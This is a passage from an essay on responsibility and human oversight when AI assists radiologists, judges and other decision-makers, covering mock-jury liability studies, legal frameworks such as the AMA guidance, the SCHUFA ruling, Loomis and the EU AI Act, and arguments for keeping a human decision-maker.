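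Time is the condition with the least direct evidence here. Everyone in the drone study had the same seven seconds, so the results can't show what more time would have done. People monitor machines less well when other tasks compete for their attention, which suggests that workload matters. Working with AI may take longer than working alone. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap* reports that AI detection adds between about 9 and 34 seconds to the part of a colonoscopy in which the doctor inspects the bowel. A hospital that counts on its software to shorten each reading may be cutting the time needed to check the software's output. When a machine decides in fractions of a second, no realistic amount of extra time would be enough, and people can exert control only through limits they set beforehand.

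Feedback has the most evidence behind it, but the findings conflict. Berger and colleagues' comparison tentatively favours it, while the rectangle experiment suggests its effect may be limited. The students in that experiment learned after every trial whether they had been correct, and had 50 practice trials with each system, yet the weaker students still relied too little on the strong system. The screen showed them their own score but not the score they would have had by always following the light.

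A radiology department could supply that comparison by showing each radiologist how their overrides had turned out and what would have happened without them. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a 2026 review, recommends that doctors also report the AI's errors, in a way that adds little to their workload. A department could also slip old scans with known, unflagged bleeds into the worklist, so that radiologists saw a missed bleed more often than once in 218 scans. This would measure how closely they were still looking, and each bleed they overlooked would give them feedback without harming a patient.

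## How blame and liability fall in practice

A family can still sue a radiologist who lacked the time or authority to correct a model. To win a negligence claim in the United States or Britain, the family has to show that the radiologist's care fell below the standard expected of a competent professional and that this caused the harm. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and the rest can take years, so researchers have few verdicts about AI to study. Instead, they have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

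### Mock juries and a missed bleed

In an experiment published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and co-authors gave 1,334 US adults two lawsuits to judge. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the five versions. One left out AI, and the others varied whether AI had found the problem and whether participants learned its error rate. These are the main results for the missed bleed:

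| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the story | just over 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the AI's answer changed how people judged it. Part of that change is reasonable, because a correct flag shows that the bleed was detectable and gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But a jury hears only about a flag that turned out to be right. With an average commercial product and Stockholm's rate of bleeding, about 47 of every 87 flags would be false alarms. A radiologist who correctly dismissed all 47 would get no credit in court, because none of those patients has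 a reason to sue.

The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of scans the model cleared that do show a bleed. For the best product in Stockholm it was 17 out of 3,704, or about 0.5%. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes. That doesn't fully explain the fall from half to a third, because in those versions the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Participants may also have reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if a usually accurate model missed it.

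The choice of error rate could therefore matter in court. A low false omission rate helps a radiologist who agreed with the model that a scan was clear. A radiologist who rejected a correct flag would want the jury to know how many of the model's flags are false alarms.

A real jury hears witnesses and deliberates before it votes. The participants also judged only the radiologist, so the results don't show how much they would have blamed the hospital or the developer.

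### One reading or two

Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result can also change the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up by the same group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its 282 participants read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag; in the other, they read it both before and after. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read it once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

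A gap of 22 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance in a study of this size, but its cause is uncertain. Participants might have given the radiologist who read the scan twice credit for the extra reading or for forming a first opinion without the AI. The extra reading did not help the patient in the story, since the radiologist reached the same wrong answer both times.

A hospital could therefore adopt this routine and reduce its legal risk without finding more bleeds. The evidence that judging first improves accuracy is mixed, as the knee radiologists showed. The routine might add little time, because only the flagged scans would need another look, and in Stockholm those were about 5% of the total. A harder problem is that many departments use the software to move suspicious scans to the top of the worklist. A radiologist who sees that a scan has been moved up already knows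 that the model flagged it, so the first reading is no longer independent.

### Punishment for following advice

Mock jurors don't have to spend their own money to punish someone. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) ran an experiment in which punishment did cost money. Real decision-makers first chose between selfish and generous behaviour after receiving advice from an AI, advice from a person, or no advice. Evaluators then decided whether to give up some of their own money to punish the decision-makers, and rated how responsible they and their advisers were.

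Evaluators punished generous behaviour very little. Compared with decisions made without advice, they punished selfish behaviour less when it followed selfish advice and more when it went against advice to be generous. Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person, but evaluators rated selfish decision-makers as more responsible when the advice they had followed came from an AI.

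The pattern resembles the mock juries' verdicts on the missed bleed. Evaluators punished people slightly less when the advice was bad, and more when they had rejected good advice. The evaluators may have been milder because they saw the choice as less deliberate, the explanation Leib and colleagues had proposed in advance, rather than because they shifted part of a fixed amount of blame to the adviser.

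The comparison has limits, because an honest misreading of a scan differs morally from a selfish choice. Bad advice is also a weak excuse when a professional could easily have checked it. Leib and colleagues cite American lawyers who relied on AI-generated material in court and were fined between $1,000 and $15,000.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here it is the technology that is protected, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

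*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed, when it was actually stuck open. The paper also discusses the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. In both cases, public attention focused heavily on the operators' mistakes.

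Elish's idea supports a serious objection to talk of shared responsibility. A hospital may describe its radiologists and its software as partners, but only the radiologist's name appears on the radiology report. If nobody has settled what the developer and the hospital must answer for, the radiologist may be left with all the blame.

The mock-jury results support this objection less than they seem to. Participants judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI had correctly found the bleed and the radiologist rejected its finding, so the AI had not failed. In the version closest to Elish's cases, the AI missed the bleed too, and participants were slightly easier on the radiologist than when there was no AI. Still, half of them found against the radiologist, even though the software had given false reassurance.

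A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blame can fall on one person even when others contributed. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its poor supervision of drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs help, and Uber had given that job to one person.

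The objection is strongest when responsibility is shared vaguely. Writing down a radiologist's duties can protect the radiologist if the developer's and the hospital's duties are written down too.

### Why agreeing with the model is safer

A radiologist who learned of the mock juries' verdicts would have a reason to follow every AI flag. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, says in the Penn State article that radiologists face strong pressure not to disagree with AI, because disagreeing mistakenly will count against them. Patients then face anxiety and follow-up tests, and everyone pays more for health care.

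The earlier threshold for raising an alarm was 5% when a missed bleed was 19 times as bad for patients as a false alarm. Suppose instead that the radiologist considers only their own interests. An unnecessary repeat scan causes them 1 unit of trouble, losing a lawsuit causes them 100, and every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit. If juries find against them 56% of the time, as in the version without AI, a miss causes them 56 units of trouble on average, and they should order the scan whenever the chance of bleeding is above about 1.8%. If the model flagged the scan and juries find against them 73% of the time, the threshold falls to about 1.4%.

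Suppose a careful radiologist puts the chance of bleeding at 3% on each of 100 flagged scans. Repeating all 100 would catch 3 bleeds, a benefit of 57 units to patients, and cause 97 false alarms, a harm of 97 units. The repeat scans would do more harm than good, but ordering them would protect the radiologist. In this example, most of the incentive to order too many scans exists because other people bear the harm, and that part would exist without AI. The penalty for rejecting a correct flag strengthens the incentive.

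These figures show an incentive, but neither jury study measured whether real radiologists respond to it. Liability can also create the opposite incentive. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an older argument that the law discourages doctors from using AI to improve care. Doctors are generally safe from liability when they follow the usual standard of care. If a model recommends an unusually high dose of a drug, following the advice is legally risky even when the model is right, so doctors are safest using AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

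The two arguments are compatible. In both cases, the doctor is safest with the option that will look most conventional after something goes wrong, whether or not it agrees with the model. Repeating a scan after a flag is ordinary cautious medicine, but giving an unusual dose is not.

Medical Protection, a British organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes, warns that doctors may face negligence claims if they reject good AI advice, and may become a "liability sink" if they follow bad advice (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). British patients may also find it hard to claim against the software's maker. Courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. Standalone AI therefore appears to fall outside the Act, although AI built into a physical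 product would be covered. The Law Commission plans to review the rules.

### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, wants to move some of this risk away from physicians. In an AMA survey (2026), 81% of physicians used AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. Clear liability rules ranked first among the regulatory steps they thought would build trust in AI.

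In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that gives physicians, developers and health systems distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians can't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when they have so little control over how others develop and install it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its guiding principle is that accountability should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

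In separate, non-binding guidance released on 13 October, the AMA applied similar reasoning to AI agents, systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* reports that the guidance assigns accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

The principle resembles the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose an update makes the head-scan model miss faint bleeds, and the developer could correct this with 500 hours of work. If the developer doesn't fix it, 100 hospitals might spend a total of 5,000 hours a year rereading scans, 50 hours each, and still miss some bleeds. Making the developer pay for the harm gives it a reason to fix the fault. But if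 the radiologist could have prevented a death by opening an earlier scan, the radiologist should be responsible under the same principle.

The principle doesn't always single out one party, because several may each have been able to prevent the same death. It also requires good records. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* sets out another three-way division and notes that courts can't establish what caused a harm unless someone can reconstruct which version of the model ran, what its output was and how uncertain that output was. It therefore proposes version histories, time-stamped logs and a brief written reason for each override.

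In November 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, went further and called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Under its proposal, AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Hospitals and insurers that require a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA also wants protection for physicians who decline to use a tool or to follow its recommendation.

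Protecting physicians whether they follow or reject the model's advice would reduce the pressure to agree with it, but could leave a patient with nobody to claim against. In the mock-jury case, the AI correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist rejected its finding. The developer had supplied a working product, so if the law protected every refusal, including a careless one, the family might get no compensation from either. A better rule would protect a physician who gave a competent reason for disagreeing, while one who barely looked at the scan would remain subject to ordinary negligence law.

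The AMA represents doctors, so its proposals favour them, and other parties have reasons to resist. One likely dispute is over indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover another's losses. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework targets such clauses in vendors' contracts. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, AI vendors may resist giving hospitals a broad indemnity. Hospitals would take on more risk whenever they made a tool compulsory, which is often how they get consistent use.

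### Insurers and hospitals

Malpractice insurers, who have an interest in a simple rule, hold that AI is a tool and that a practitioner who signs off on its wrong reading is liable. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim* presents this position as settled. Following the model doesn't by itself meet the standard of care. Insurers also want doctors to record why they agreed or disagreed with the software and what they did next.

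This rule makes it easy to identify whom to sue, and the notes would help a hospital learn which overrides were justified. But the rule treats a radiologist who ignored an obvious bleed much like one whom the developer had misled about the product's weaknesses. Negligence law distinguishes the two better, because it depends on what a competent radiologist would have done with the same information. The rule also does nothing to make developers improve their products unless a doctor or insurer can recover the damages from them.

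Hospitals agree with the AMA more about developers than about their own duties. Tanner reports a conference talk by Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Anderson said that many health systems and leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who would control AI agents and be responsible for them. He said that health care providers remain liable in most US states, and that hospitals worry that clinicians may not know the reasons for an agent's actions. He saw signs of change in Utah, which was considering shared liability. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, had obtained malpractice insurance.

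Until the law changes, hospitals can negotiate liability in their contracts with developers. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides on the website of the malpractice insurance provider NSO, advises buyers to demand that the developer help with monitoring, indemnify them and carry adequate insurance. It also advises them to refuse disclaimers in the terms of use, and to judge risk by how likely an error is, whether anyone could catch it, and how much harm it could do. An error by a head-scan model could do serious harm, and when only one person is reading scans at night, there are few chances to catch it. A contract can make the developer reimburse the hospital without undoing the harm to the patient, and a small developer's promise to pay is worth little without insurance.

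Hospitals have a weaker case for avoiding responsibility when they could have tested the product. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside test, it missed 67% of the patients who had the condition. The US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared it, so oversight fell to each hospital. A hospital could have measured that failure rate from its records, which a single doctor could hardly have done.

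New California laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI behaves in patient care, according to Pitts and Hennessy (2026) in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*. Many other places have no specific rule, though general negligence laws still apply there. Becker's Hospital Review cites a 2025 World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the organization's European region reported liability standards for AI errors. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses "accountability vacuum" to mean a failure to assign duties and carry them out, and states that the term does not mean an absence of law.

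### Two courts on who decided

Liability often depends on who made the decision. Outside medicine, courts have developed different tests for this, including one from a German credit case. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. EU data protection law restricts decisions that seriously affect people and rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

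In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the defence that a credit agency decides nothing when it scores a borrower. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain how the agency had produced the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it. Such scoring is therefore lawful only under an exception, such as the borrower's explicit consent or a law that authorises it and protects the borrower's interests.

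The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a different approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. When sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge mentioned his high risk scores from COMPAS, the software whose scores influenced participants in the earlier anchoring experiment. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret.

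The court upheld the sentence because the score had not determined it. The judge had given other reasons and later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The court ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report that gives judges a score must also include a warning about the score's limitations.

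The European test depends on how closely the final decision follows the score. Like the information-based measure of a person's share, it can't distinguish careful agreement from automatic approval. The court also gave no figure for how much reliance counts as "strongly". The Wisconsin test depends on whether the judge had enough other reasons, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them. The judges who gave longer sentences after rolling a high number could presumably have cited respectable reasons for them. The warnings are also a weak safeguard, since similar wording made no clear difference to predictions in the COMPAS experiment.

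An organisation could get better evidence of a model's influence by withholding its output in a random sample of cases and comparing those decisions with the rest. If they hardly differed, the model had little influence. This would be easier to do with credit applications than with patients who might be bleeding.

The two cases concerned data protection and fair sentencing, so neither settles who compensates an injured patient, but their reasoning would place responsibility on different parties. Suppose radiologists almost always sign what the model reports. By analogy with SCHUFA, the model's maker would owe patients an explanation, because the model's output was in effect the decision. By analogy with *Loomis*, the decision would remain the radiologist's as long as the radiologist could point to independent findings. The European approach protects better against a moral crumple zone, because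 it places duties on the organisation that built the score.

### The EU's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight before anything goes wrong. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. According to Cognizant's summary of Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the systems, and keep their automatic logs for at least six months.

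The duty does not yet apply to AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device, which would cover most head-scan software. For these products, the Act originally set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. For uses such as credit scoring and sentencing, the original date was August 2026 and the proposed limit was December 2027, so the duty may already bind banks and courts, depending on whether the postponement took effect.

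Compensation follows separate rules. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective model can claim against its manufacturer without proving fault. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, and a single missed bleed may not prove that, because every such model misses some bleeds.

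The oversight duty could make the hospital's own conduct an issue in such disputes. If a hospital named a radiologist as the overseer but allowed only one minute for each scan, the radiologist could argue that the hospital had never provided the authority and support that the Act requires.

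## Reasons to keep a human decision-maker that do not depend on accuracy

Many of the usual reasons for involving a person assume that the person improves the decision. Those reasons no longer hold if a model is more accurate alone than with anyone checking it, as experiments suggest already happens on some tasks. Some health systems may soon let models act alone. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company Vara gained European certification in September 2026 for software that can report normal breast-screening exams in 32 countries without a radiologist reviewing them.

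Keeping a human decision-maker is hardest to justify when a model that sentences offenders or allocates treatment makes fewer mistakes alone than with any human check. If removing the person would still be a loss, the reason must be something other than accuracy.

### A model that does better alone

*Iudicium ex Machinae* (Thomsen, 2020) sets out the argument for letting software determine criminal sentences. The premises are that a properly designed system would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do, and that there is a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest. The conclusion is that, all else being equal, courts ought to use the system. Anyone who accepts the claim about accuracy but wants judges to keep deciding has to show that all else is not equal.

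Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. A person then reviews every case from the same file and overrules the model 400 times, correctly in 100 cases and wrongly in 300. That leaves 700 errors, 200 more than without the human review.

American courts provide some evidence that human checks can do this kind of harm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations about releasing defendants before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, so a court that could identify those judges would do best to let them keep overriding it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that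 judges in several places often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number detained.

Not every model is this good. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which a bail tool wrongly predicted reoffending more often than judges did. The hard case also applies only when the person and the model work from the same file. Someone who learns a fact that isn't in the file might still improve on the model's decision.

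### Respect

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people should make certain life-altering decisions even if a model would always reach the same conclusions as human experts:

1. People owe one another recognition respect, the respect due to someone simply for being a human moral agent.
2. When a judge or doctor has a duty to a particular person and a decision will alter that person's life, respect requires someone who grasps the stakes to make the decision and bear its moral weight.
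3. A model can't bear that weight, because it has no self-awareness and doesn't share human vulnerability.
4. Leaving the decision to a model therefore fails to respect the person, even when the decision is correct.

On this view, a person facing life in prison deserves more than a calculation about people who resemble them. A judge should consider their circumstances, understand what the sentence will do to their life, and not find it easy to impose. Human Rights Watch's *Can Algorithms Save Us from Human Error?* (2019) similarly argues that freeing a judge from responsibility for taking away someone's liberty offends human dignity, even if an algorithm would decide more rationally. Susienka thinks decision-makers who hand over hard moral choices lose something too, because they get less practice at making them and may stop feeling responsible for their society's rules.

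The best objection is that being considered as an individual may not be worth a worse outcome. An offender who serves an extra year because a judge wrongly overruled the model may take little comfort from how carefully the judge thought about the case. A human decision also doesn't guarantee close attention. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that people in a busy court or welfare office may face a powerful stranger who ranks them quickly and may dislike them, which could be more humiliating than an impersonal calculation. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), simple decision trees with only a few inputs can accurately model judges' bail decisions. Judges may still think about each defendant as a person, but much of what they learn seems to make little difference to what they decide.

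The result can also depend heavily on the judge. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites a study of the American asylum system in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although the system assigned cases at random. An applicant assigned to the stricter judge would have good reason to prefer a decision by a model.

In her reply, Susienka concedes that a model may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might reasonably choose one. She still claims that something is lost, even when the loss is worth accepting. Some of the people affected seem to agree. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even knowing that the judge might make more errors. Dhami herself prefers the algorithm, and in the remark Tasioulas quotes she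 doesn't say how many extra errors the offenders would have accepted.

A court might try to satisfy both sides by having the model choose the sentence and a judge deliver it. *Justice by Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on sentencing, tests this idea with an imaginary Judge Joe, who uses a program that performs as well as a competent judge. Joe could reject the program's sentences but always follows them. The paper argues that the sentences are therefore not really his, and that it makes sense to ask him why he relies on the program but not why a particular offender got four years.

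Joe could still listen to offenders and explain their sentences to them, which has some value. But his approval would mean even less if the court forbade him to withhold it, and if he began to withhold it, he would add errors. Respect in Susienka's sense requires a human with the power to overrule, and that power also lets the human add errors.

### Value choice

Another argument starts from the choices built into every decision system:

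1. To turn evidence into decisions, a system needs a target to predict and a threshold for acting.
2. The target and the threshold determine which mistakes the system will tend to make and who will suffer from them.
3. Data alone can't show which mistakes are worth accepting, and the people who bear the cost can fairly ask someone to defend the choice.
4. A model can't take responsibility for such a defence, so people must make the choice.

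Lowering the head-scan model's threshold means fewer missed bleeds but more needless scans. Susienka gives the example of a bank whose model rejects some reliable borrowers because the bank cares more about avoiding bad loans than about judging every applicant correctly.

People disagree even about what a sentencing algorithm should aim for. Thomsen notes that a model can learn to predict rain from weather records because they show whether it rained. Court records show what sentences judges gave, but not whether those sentences were just. If courts have punished people too harshly, a model trained on their records will learn to do the same. Thomsen would instead have people program the system from a theory of just punishment. But some theories aim to reduce crime and others to give offenders what they deserve. Thomsen suggests a way to combine rival theories, though someone would still have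 to decide how much weight to give each one.

None of this shows that a person has to decide each case. A hospital could decide how many needless scans it would accept to avoid one missed bleed, publish its reasons, and let the model apply that threshold to everyone. Patients could challenge one published threshold more easily than thousands of separate judgements. Huq argues that automated decisions do have reasons behind them, which people supplied when they designed the system.

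*Justice by Algorithm* accepts a version of this objection. It allows algorithms to determine sentences if "public agents", people with the standing to act for the political community, keep meaningful control over them. These agents could be the designers rather than the judge. A private company could do the work only under effective democratic control. This condition matters in practice because a private company made COMPAS and kept its formula secret. The value-choice argument is therefore a good reason not to let a vendor set the thresholds, even if it permits automation.

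Tasioulas replies that answering for a system's design differs from answering for a decision. Designers answer to everyone affected as a group, whereas a judge answers directly to the defendant. That is true, but it supports the argument from respect and doesn't show that anyone needs to weigh the harms afresh in every case.

A better reply is that people who write rules can't foresee every case. Susienka draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding for the idea that applying a law to a particular person keeps open the question of whether the law is right. A judge who repeatedly has to impose a harsh sentence may notice an injustice that the designers missed. However, a court could preserve some of this by having judges study a random sample of the model's sentences and report on whether its settings are fair. This review wouldn't change individual sentences, so it would add no errors to them.

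A fixed threshold also works badly when the people affected want different things. The older patient with a small clot in the lung, for example, had to choose between a risk of bleeding and a risk of another clot. No hospital can make that choice in advance for every patient. A model could take the patient's preference as an input, but many patients need to talk to someone before they know what they prefer.

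### Contestability

People may also need a way to challenge a decision:

1. A decision can rest on a false record or leave out a fact that the system's designers didn't foresee.
2. The affected person may be the only one who knows about the mistake.
3. It is unfair to hold people to a decision that they have no chance to correct.
4. They therefore need someone who can hear their reasons, understand why those reasons matter, and change the decision.

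Huq discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Some laws already recognise this interest. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* explains that the EU data protection law at issue in the SCHUFA case sometimes gives people a right to human intervention so that they can contest an automated decision. China and some American states have adopted related protections.

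The objection is that an appeal process could provide all this without a human making the first decision. Taylor needed someone to correct the decision, and it didn't matter to her whether a person or a machine had made it.

An appeal can also improve accuracy when a routine check doesn't, because the person appealing may supply information that was not in the file. In the numerical case, suppose half of the 500 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 5% of the 9,500 with correct ones, making 250 justified appeals and 475 unjustified ones. If officials correct 150 of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverse 95 of the correct ones, total errors fall from 500 to 445.

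| Arrangement | Errors per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 500 |
| Person reviews every case from the same file | 700 |
| Model decides and a person hears appeals | 445 |

Huq doubts that even appeals would help. He expects wealth, education and social class to influence who appeals, and thinks officials would struggle to tell honest claims from false ones. In this example, appeals would add errors overall if officials mistakenly reversed more than about 32% of the correct decisions they reviewed. He would rather spend the money on audits that improve the model for everyone. He adds that the law often limits the relevant facts to a short list, which leaves little room for new reasons.

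These are good arguments for auditing models as well as hearing appeals. They are weaker arguments for having no appeals, because a false record matters even when only a few facts are relevant. An audit also wouldn't help Catherine Taylor find a home this year if it only improved later models.

The best argument for having a human make the first decision is that some people will never appeal. They may be ill, unable to understand the letter, or unaware that the record is wrong. In this example, half of those with wrong decisions don't appeal. But routine review wouldn't serve them well either, since it corrects only 100 of the model's 500 errors and creates 300 new ones. A court or welfare office would do better to make appeals easier, for instance by giving everyone who faces a severe penalty an automatic hearing and someone to help them prepare.

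A modern language model can read a letter of appeal and reconsider a decision in light of it, so the need for decisions to be contestable does not by itself prove that a human must hear the appeal. If a model handled appeals more accurately than officials and had the authority to change the result, the main remaining reason to have a human hear them would be respect for the person appealing.

### At what number each argument gives way

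If a human check adds 200 errors per 10,000 decisions, each person faces an extra 2% risk of a wrong decision. In sentencing, suppose every extra error means an unjustified year in prison. The average cost is then 7.3 days in prison per offender. If the average offender would accept *d* extra days in prison to have a human judge, respect can justify the check up to this number of extra errors per 10,000:

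10,000 × *d* / 365.

| Extra time the average offender would accept for a human judge | Extra errors per 10,000 at which respect gives way |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 27 |
| 1 week | 192 |
| 30 days | 822 |

For an offender who would give up a week to have a human judge, the argument from respect narrowly fails at 200 extra errors. But the week is compared with an average loss, when a few people actually lose a whole year so that everyone can have a human judge. Someone who thinks that many small benefits can't justify a lost year for anyone will accept almost no extra errors, while those who regard a human decision as a right will accept many more. Even this right seems to have a limit, since Susienka concedes that a model may sometimes be the best option.

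A court could learn more about *d* by telling defendants the error rates of the judge and the model and letting them choose between the two. But their choices would be hard to interpret if defendants expected one to be more lenient. Communities also sometimes give up accuracy for human control. Huq reports that in 2018, after pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes and went back to having people decide, though they found far fewer.

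If a public body has set the threshold, can defend it, and keeps it under review, the value-choice argument doesn't justify accepting even one extra error to keep a human decision-maker. The exception is a decision that should depend on which risks the affected person would rather run. If people can appeal in time and get help doing so, contestability doesn't justify an extra error either. If they can't, a routine check based on the same file still doesn't solve the problem, because nobody hears their new reasons.

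### Sentences and scans

Tasioulas expects the balance for and against automation to vary with the values at stake in each kind of decision. Reading head scans is among the tasks where it is easiest to accept a model that does better alone than with a human check. Suppose the 200 extra errors from a human check are 20 missed bleeds and 180 false alarms, and that one in ten of those missed bleeds leads to a death that treatment would have prevented. The check then causes two deaths and 180 unnecessary follow-ups per 10,000 patients.

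When a radiologist decides whether a scan shows a bleed, each patient gets the attention of someone they will probably never meet. But the question is factual and involves no judgement of the patient, and the doctor treating them can still explain the result and take the time to discuss what it means. Very few extra errors are therefore enough to outweigh respect for the patient as a reason to keep the radiologist's decision. The hospital can defend using one threshold for all its patients, who seldom have reasons of their own to dispute what the image shows. It can also give the model useful information, such as an earlier scan, beforehand. If a hospital had good evidence that its model was better alone, it should let the model decide whether there is a bleed. It would still need radiologists to read the rest of the scan, and it would still have to answer for the model's mistakes.

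A criminal sentence passes judgement on the offender. According to *Justice by Algorithm*, a longer sentence expresses stronger condemnation, which can show victims that their community takes their rights seriously. This is a reason to have someone with public standing endorse the sentence, but a weaker reason to let a judge choose its length. The guilty verdict already condemns the offender, and a fixed fine can express disapproval even though no judge chose the amount.

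A stronger reason for caution is that courts can't measure sentencing errors the way hospitals can measure errors in radiology. Later scans and the patient's recovery can show whether there was a bleed, but no later test shows whether four years in prison was just. The figure of 200 extra errors depends on an agreed standard of just punishment. Without one, some of the judge's 300 "wrong" overrides may be reasonable disagreements with the theory behind the model, so a court could never be sure that its model was more accurate without the judge. Bail is closer to radiology, because courts can see whether released defendants return for trial, though they can't see what detained defendants would have done.

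Automated sentencing also concentrates power. Thomsen concludes that automated sentencing is permissible in principle but may be unwise to attempt, because harsh punishment has political appeal (penal populism). Legislatures can already raise sentences by passing laws, but a government that controlled the software might lengthen thousands of sentences by quietly changing one setting. Judges who can refuse to apply an unjust setting offer some protection, even if their overrides in ordinary cases do more harm than good.

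Allocating scarce treatment has something in common with both. A model could estimate how much each patient would benefit, and the hospital could check those estimates against what happened later. A public body would have to decide whether the patients expected to benefit most should always go first, or sometimes those who are worse off or have waited longer. A doctor would still need to ask each patient whether they wanted the treatment.
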